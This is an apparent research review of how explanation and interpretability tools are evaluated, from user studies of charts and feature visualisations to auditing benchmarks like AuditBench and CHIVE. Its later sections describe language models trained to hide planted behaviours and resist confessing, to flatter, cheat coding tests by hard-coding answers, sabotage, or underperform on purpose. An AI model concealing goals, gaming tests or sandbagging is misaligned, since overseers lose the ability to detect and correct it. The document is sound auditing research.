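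Field studies are better at revealing whether a tool fits into people's work. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, developed with data scientists at a financial institution, that groups a model's predictions by the reasons behind them. It began as a web application and went through several versions before the data scientists asked for one inside the Jupyter notebooks where they already built their models. With the website, they had to save their data to a file and upload it. In the notebook, they could pass data straight to the display, select a group of cases and get that group back for further analysis.

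A laboratory study could easily miss this, because the experimenter usually loads the data before the participant arrives. Suppose the display saves three minutes per analysis, but exporting and uploading the data takes five. The study would record a three-minute saving, but people at work would sensibly stop using the tool. Chan and colleagues interviewed five data scientists for an hour each. They did not measure the benefit of moving to the notebook, and they list the lack of a quantitative study as a limitation. Still, the request came from people with real work to do, so it is better evidence about their workflow than a rating given after a demonstration.

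Other developers have made the same choice. *SuperNOVA* (Wang, Munechika and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 163 visualisation tools that run in notebooks and found that most of them support notebooks to fit their users' existing workflow. Tools that worked on more notebook platforms also had more citations and more stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This may be because compatibility attracts users, or because developers put more effort into tools that are already popular. Moving into a notebook can also create problems. In one study that Wang and colleagues mention, some participants were annoyed when a visualisation tool added content to their notebook. Wang and colleagues also warn that tools which change a notebook's data automatically could confuse people who already struggle to keep track of it.

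## Comparing what users say with what they achieve

Ratings are easy to collect, so many evaluations rely on them. Several experiments have recorded both people's opinions and how well they performed, so we can check whether opinions predict performance. Nearly all of these experiments used tables of data, a simulated AI or older image classifiers, so they are better evidence about how people respond to displays than about any current system.

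### Confidence and finding faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six of those problems into an exercise. In the exercise, eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored census data and a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input, so a chart can show each effect as a curve. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complex model.

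The researchers created one of the problems by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person questioned a column that listed federal employees under three different names, though ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would still work. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Their confidence that they understood the charts averaged 5.6 out of 7.

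Both numbers can be right, because someone can read a curve correctly without asking why it has a spike. The tools may even have helped, since nobody did the exercise without one for comparison. But a team that collected only the confidence ratings would not have known that people were missing most of the problems.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't accepting just any chart. Yet they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did, and about two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral. With roughly 100 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard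 deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one.

One result from the survey also supports using ratings, because the tool that users rated better was the one they read more accurately. GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users, were more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort.

People can use a tool well even when they misunderstand part of it. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine learning practitioners tried a new explanation tool on a practical task. Most used it successfully to answer questions, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each class was before the model saw any evidence.

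*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of SHAP, also had mixed results. (This is a different Naqvi from the one who wrote about sample sizes.) In the study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored data about the Titanic's passengers and then answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. The researchers think novices did better because they studied every chart while experts skimmed, but the gap is smaller than its standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7, though they got a fifth to a quarter of the answers wrong.

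The novices read closely and found unusual cases that the experts overlooked, but they also tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data. The experts were more sceptical, though not always for good reasons. Several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two correctly told these apart. An evaluator should therefore not assume that low trust means good judgement.

### Guessing a model's answer and making a decision

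Some studies do measure performance, but on a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the real work. Commonly, people are shown an explanation and asked to guess the model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether performance on such a task predicts how well people make the decision themselves.

The participants looked at 24 photographs of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for three in four plates. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation.

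In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In a separate experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

| Task and measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing: people who trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% |
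| Guessing: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Guessing: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: people who trusted this kind more | 35% | 65% |
| Deciding: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferred kind of explanation changed with the task. When they made their own decisions, most preferred the ingredient lists, even though they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with them. The scores for guessing were the same for both kinds of explanation, so they could not be used to predict this problem.

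Explanations still helped overall. People who saw them made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation and 46% for those without the AI. But always following the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

Which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong recommendations, the advantage of showing similar plates is

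$$[0.78(1-e) + 0.63e] - [0.81(1-e) + 0.48e] = 0.18e - 0.03.$$

With $e = 0.25$, as in the experiment, this is only 1.5 percentage points, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy. If the AI were wrong less than one time in six, the ingredient lists would lead to higher overall accuracy. That threshold is rough, since the three-point gap when the AI was right could be due to chance. An evaluator should report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, because the overall average hides the 15-point difference that matters most for oversight.

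The two experiments differed in more than the task. For example, only the people who guessed saw the true fat content, and those who decided received $5 instead of $2. These differences make it harder to be sure the task caused the change in preference. The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

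*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also found that success at guessing didn't carry over to other tasks. It reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat, and they saw either its formula or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version for all but one flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

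People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input version with its formula hidden. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it more closely.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the flat far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the error. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no true price, but seeing the formula also led to worse estimates for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, had very similar results.

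For the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. If $u_1$ is someone's first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction, the weight they give to the model's advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the unusual prices.

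These results don't mean that hiding a formula is always better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the formula to work out which flats the model would misprice, which is the kind of work an auditor does. The experiments tested people who were using the model to estimate prices, so they are weak evidence about whether seeing the formula helps an auditor.

### Easy and hard tests of the same pictures

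Guessing can also give misleading results when the examples are too easy, as a series of experiments on image classifiers shows. To see what a unit in a classifier responds to, researchers can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible, producing a synthetic image called a feature visualisation. A simpler method is to collect ordinary photographs that activate the unit most, much as Neuronpedia collects passages of text.

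Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared natural photographs with synthetic feature visualizations in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), which reports experiments with 10 and 23 people. Participants studied images that activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, they chose correctly 92% of the time after studying photographs and 82% after studying synthetic images, compared with 50% by chance.

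People were more accurate with the photographs than with the synthetic images, and when they answered correctly, they were also more often very confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images seemed were less informative. They varied widely between people and averaged neutral, even though the images clearly helped. In the second experiment, people with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it.

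Photographs showed no clear advantage when people were asked a different question. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered a square in one of two places on a photograph and asked 323 online workers which version would activate the unit more strongly. People who saw no reference images got 60% right, and people who saw photographs, synthetic images or a mixture got 66–68%. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored about 63%. The results for each kind of image had margins of three to five points, so there could still be a small difference between them, but the study found nothing close to the earlier ten-point gap.

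Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked the first kind of question again, using nine classifiers and over 1,900 people. For every model, participants again did better with photographs than with synthetic images, scoring about 80% with photographs. The test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least out of a very large collection. For two of the models, the researchers also tested slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, with the same reference images. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

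So a score of 80% meant that people could recognise extreme cases, which is much less than understanding what a unit does. The passages on an SAE feature's page that activate it most strongly can mislead in the same way, so evaluators should include test sentences that activate the feature only moderately.

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Automatic scores would be cheaper, but they are also proxies. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual measures for SAEs trained on image models. The measures did not correlate with each other or with a score that the researchers had checked in a user study, so an evaluator could reach a different conclusion by picking a different measure.

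Borowski and colleagues reviewed earlier studies with human participants and found that those reporting that explanations helped slightly outnumbered those with inconclusive or negative results. More recent work reviewed by Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues suggests that how much people over-rely on an AI depends on how hard the task is, how clear the explanation is and what incentives people have. It also suggests that a good explanation can make an answer easier to check.

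### Why ratings and results come apart

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the mismatch, but the experiments isolate only some of them. The clearest case is test difficulty. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel changed only the photographs people judged, so that change must have caused the drop in scores. An easy test can therefore exaggerate how much people understand. But difficulty can't explain everything. Guessing the food AI's answers was hard, with people getting only 64% right, and that test still didn't distinguish between the two kinds of explanation.

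Too much information can also distract people from an obvious problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment, with 800 people. Half saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model. The warning removed their disadvantage for one unusual flat and reduced it for the other, more extreme one, though the results don't clearly show that it disappeared there. The experiment isolates the benefit of the warning, but it is weaker evidence about information overload, because a warning could also help people who hadn't thought to compare the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

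A display may also persuade people because it looks authoritative. One of Kaur's participants reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The scrambled charts kept the same appearance but had different content, and people's confidence in the model fell, so appearance alone did not determine it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested another kind of authority by telling one group that the predictions came from a human expert. People followed the "expert" and the model about equally closely. Neither experiment compared a polished chart with a plain one, so the effect of polish is still unknown. An evaluator could show the same faulty results to one group as a chart and to another as a simple table, and count how many people in each notice the fault.

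People may also feel they understand when they don't. Kaur and colleagues found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial, yet their confidence was still high. This is consistent with a false sense of understanding, but no condition in the study changed only that feeling. In the first experiment on apartment prices, people were slightly more confident in the two-input model whose workings they could see than in the eight-input model whose workings were hidden, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, yet they followed both models' predictions equally. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. A study could test for a false sense of understanding by having half the users explain a chart in writing before they rate their understanding. If their ratings were lower than the other half's, the usual ratings would probably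 be too high.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains their results. To guess the AI's answer, people had to study the explanation, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. When they made their own decisions, they could skip the explanation and trust the AI, perhaps because a list of ingredients made it seem competent. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the guessing task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. But the group was small and mostly graduate students, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to talk or stay silent, so the effort explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

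Asking people to think aloud helps show why they get stuck, but it may also make them more careful than they would be at work. Measuring success in separate, silent sessions is safer.

None of these experiments measures how much participants' wish to please the researcher affects their ratings. That wish could easily raise ratings when developers test their own system without a baseline, as in the ConceptViz study. It does not explain the reversal in the food experiments well, because the same team designed both kinds of explanation and participants had no obvious reason to favour either. To measure the effect, an evaluator could tell half the participants that the research team built tool A and the other half that it built tool B. If each tool got higher ratings from the people who thought the team had built it, the wish to please would be part of the reason for those ratings.

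### What ratings are good for

Comments and ratings help developers find the parts of a display that confuse people. Kaur's participants complained about unexplained numbers and about charts with different scales. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, novices asked what the colours and axes meant, and experts wanted to know how SHAP calculated its values. A developer can act on complaints like these after only a few sessions. But people can't report a problem they haven't noticed, and many of Kaur's participants misjudged the importance of an input because they didn't see that the scales differed.

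Ratings may also help predict whether people will adopt a tool. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference may indicate whether people intend to use an AI's advice, and one of Kaur's participants largely stopped relying on SHAP after losing confidence in its charts. But none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. Because of feature fatigue, it is also safer to ask people for ratings after they have used the tool for real work.

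People's ratings of their own ability deserve less weight. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues at first asked recruits to rate their knowledge of AI, but dropped the questionnaire because almost everyone gave themselves a high rating. Many of the first 400 people to respond online also scored highly on an objective test, but interviews showed that most of those who took part knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers had to start recruiting again through universities and professional networks.

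Confidence ratings become much more informative when the evaluator collects one for each answer and compares them with the results. Suppose users of two tools each get 60% of their answers right and have an average confidence of 5.5 out of 7:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tool B | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

A questionnaire at the end of the session would probably show no difference between tools A and B, even though only users of tool B have some idea which of their answers need checking.

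## Measuring whether a tool makes investigations succeed

The most direct way to find out whether a tool helps people investigate models is to count how many investigations succeed with and without it. The evaluator gives investigators a model with a hidden property that the evaluator already knows, changes only the tools, and checks how often they find it. If $s_T$ is the success rate with the tool and $s_B$ the rate with the baseline, the tool's uplift is

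$$U = s_T - s_B.$$

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in language models use auditing games, in which one team trains a problem into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the problem is, tries to discover it. In 2025 Anthropic argued for using AI agents as auditors because people can play each game only once, they vary in skill, and few are qualified to play. Researchers can start an agent from the same state as many times as they like, which makes it practical to measure over thousands of runs how much a tool helps.

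### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues apply this design to 13 tool configurations using AuditBench, their set of 56 models. Every model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one group of models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

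Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to teach the model to hide it. They taught the behaviour with either 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 or 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. They report in a blog post that, at that stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. They then trained half of the models to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and trained the other half with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

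The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool:

| Kind of tool | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 4 | Starts the target's answer for it, has it write the user's next message, has it continue plain text, or supplies Petri's summaries of test conversations |
| Automated prompting | 3 | Has another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts for one of the first three methods above, then returns all the results |
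| Reading or changing internals | 5 | Lists active SAE features, decodes a middle layer's unfinished predictions, describes the model's activity in words, or steers the model in one of two ways |

The agent worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted up to ten guesses. A language model that knew the answer counted the run as a success if any of the guesses captured the hidden behaviour. With 16 runs for each model and configuration, the benchmark involves

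$$56 \times 13 \times 16 = 11{,}648$$

investigations.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% with the three best tools. Automated prompting worked best overall. Tools that read or change the model's internals helped with the document-trained models, but even there they did less well than automated prompting.

The March 2026 blog post put the figure for chat alone at about 37%. Sheshadri and colleagues later searched the agents' transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted, and found that some models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own answer. An error in the training data for the stronger concealment method caused this. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. Anyone who plants faults should make the same check, because an accidental fault can mislead the investigator.

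Varied prompts can help an agent investigate a model, as they did with the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, and no tool for reading or changing the model's internals helped. When the automated tool had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. On the models with weaker concealment training, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when the model had been trained on documents and 14 of 16 when it had been trained on conversations.

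The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest group could accurately report a large uplift that would disappear on the hardest.

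The scoring is also generous, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised. AuditBench therefore measures how often an investigator finds a real problem, but not how often it would report one in a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's whole auditing method. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with so few models the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, and the false alarm rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

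### Many runs on few behaviours

Each AuditBench configuration has 896 runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and runs on the same behaviour are not independent evidence about a tool.

Petri's summaries, for example, lowered the agent's overall success by 4.6 points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.2 points, and the loss would be barely statistically significant. But the average combines a large gain on models that defer to users with a similarly large loss on models with a concern for animal welfare. A benchmark with a few more behaviours where the summaries help could have shown an overall gain.

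A safer analysis calculates one difference for each behaviour and treats the 14 differences as the data. If their standard deviation is $\sigma_d$, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{14}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 25 points, which makes the standard error 6.7 points. The loss from Petri's summaries could then easily be chance, but the 22.5-point gain from the best tool would still be more than three standard errors. Adding behaviours would reduce the standard error far more than repeating the runs.

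### When good evidence does not lead to the answer

Full investigations take too many resources to repeat after every small change to a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues used static tests while developing their tools. These tests evaluate a tool's output without an investigator. In one, a language model reads all the output at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge that already knows the hidden behaviour decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The tool passes on a given model if at least 10% of the pieces count as strong evidence.

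Tools that did well on these tests often did not make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underuse a tool or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The automated version reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the manual version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the start of the target's answer, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

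A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries hardly ever considered. Steering a model towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. On the easiest group of models, the agent did 5 points worse with Petri's summaries than with chat alone, and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

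Even when agents see the right evidence, they may not work out what it means. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for a tendency to agree with the user.

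These explanations are plausible but not fully tested, because they come mostly from what the agents did in their runs. The comparison between manual and automated prompting is the closest to an experiment, but it changes both the number of prompts and their quality. Researchers could separate the effects of number and quality by requiring agents to use the manual tool a fixed number of times. They could test the last explanation by giving agents the correct hypothesis among several false ones and counting how often the agents confirm the correct one.

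SAE features did help in at least one case. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the SAE tool. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

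But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the same model with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With two of the automated prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. The model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools. The benchmark also has 672 pairs of model and added tool, so a few improvements this large would probably occur by chance. The record of how the features led the agent to the right questions is better evidence than the number of successful runs.

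### Pooling several investigations

The way investigators organise their work can matter as much as their tools. In 2025, Anthropic gave an investigator agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools and had it look for a model's hidden goal, in an auditing game that teams of human researchers had played earlier. The agent found the goal in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

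For comparison, suppose that runs are independent and that someone can always recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 43\%.$$

With ten runs, it would be 75%. So pooling many runs gave about the same result as four independent attempts with a perfect judge. The remaining loss may come partly from agents making the same mistakes and partly from the difficulty of choosing between their answers.

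An evaluator should give the baseline as many attempts as the tool, or the extra attempts will look like uplift. The increase from 13% to 42% was measured on a single hidden goal, in a game Anthropic also used to develop the agent, so the increase may be smaller on other models. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning this game, but automated prompting did better on AuditBench, so anyone choosing tools for an audit would have reached a different conclusion from each test.

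### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

All these games use behaviours that researchers planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and looks for unexpected responses. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

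In one case, Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, had to explain a script containing this function:

$$\mathrm{randomNum}(\mathit{max}, \mathit{min}) = \lfloor \mathit{random} \times \mathit{max} \rfloor + \mathit{min}$$

The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

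Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims are plausible because each is an idea that the first agent chose to test.

A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline it saw nothing else. In the other conditions it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes in ordinary words the model's activity at a chosen token), or an SAE with labels from Neuronpedia. The predictor could not edit the prompt or change the model's activity, since that would mean running the experiment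 it was supposed to predict.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
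| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools beat reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also gave no improvement on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings.

The predictors used the tools and sometimes benefited, but the tools' output usually described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. Karvonen and colleagues searched the autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that one caused the other, and found one for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

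Plausible descriptions could also mislead. In one example, a user asked about the goals of people who stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favored the right answer.

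In a blog post about the work, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues explain why the tools may still be useful in practice despite these results. Anyone who can run the model can test a prompt edit directly, but auditors need internal tools most when no such test exists. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations. Auditors often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something. They can also focus on the most surprising output instead of the average case.

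But the same post argues that the results don't support practical use either. If an auditor reports that a model saw a forbidden shortcut as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have avoided the shortcut. That is a causal claim, and the tools didn't help with much simpler causal claims. Most published audits that use these tools also lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims based on the tools as suggestive, which seems right. Their results don't cover steering or switching off an SAE feature, because they had to exclude interventions.

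These tools may work better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. After narrow training, the planted topic can appear in a model's activity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so an auditor only has to notice something out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the auditor has to recognise that it matters. This would explain why the same kinds of tool helped on some AuditBench models but not in CHIVE, although the two tests also measure different things.

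Some researchers reply that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models named the cause within three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The team knew the causes when writing the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a tool provides little uplift if it suggests a hypothesis the auditor would have thought of anyway.

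### From agents to people

It is unclear how far these results apply to human investigators. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle with things a person would not, such as keeping track of a long investigation, and that this limits what the agents can show about which tools would help people. But an agent will read thousands of SAE labels, so it may benefit from a list that a person would give up on.

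Few studies test people with the same kinds of tool. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that three of four human teams found the hidden goal in the game that Anthropic's agent later won 13% of the time. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and the result can't establish the effect of a particular tool. In another game they cite, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify them.

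Some older evidence suggests that automated investigators can predict which information will help people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained machine learning models on the information that participants in a user study would see. The models learned to answer the same questions as the participants, such as whether a classifier had been trained on faulty data. When the models answered much better with one kind of explanation than with another, people showed a similar gap. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences may not carry over to people, and they recommend using the method to choose what to test in a user study, not to replace the study.

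This suggests using agents to screen tools. If capable agents get nothing from a tool's output after serious attempts, the output probably contains little useful information for the task, and an expensive study with people should have low priority. Success shows that the information is there, but people may still miss it.

Even then, the evaluator should compare the agent with people on a small sample. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues made a similar comparison between people and CLIP, a model that matches images with text and with other images. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups and asked everyone to identify the hidden triggers in an image classifier. Nine groups each saw pictures from one visualisation method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. The tenth group did best, though its lead could be chance. People did better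 than CLIP, so an evaluator who relied on CLIP would have underestimated how much the pictures revealed. Today's agents are far more capable than CLIP and might come closer to human performance.

The tools in AuditBench and CHIVE return text, so the results reflect the information a tool supplies, not its visual design. Neuronpedia and ConceptViz can draw on the same SAE labels, but neither benchmark can show which display would help a person more. To find out whether a display helps, an evaluator could randomly assign people to three groups: chat alone, chat with the SAE output as plain text, and chat with an interactive display of the same output. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the information helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the display adds.

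Such a study would need many people. If each person did one investigation, and people succeeded at the same rates as the agents in AuditBench, a study with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would need about 76 people per group to detect the best tool's improvement from 35.5% to 58.0%. It would need about 860 per group to detect the rise from 40.2% to 46.9% that internal tools produced on one set of models.
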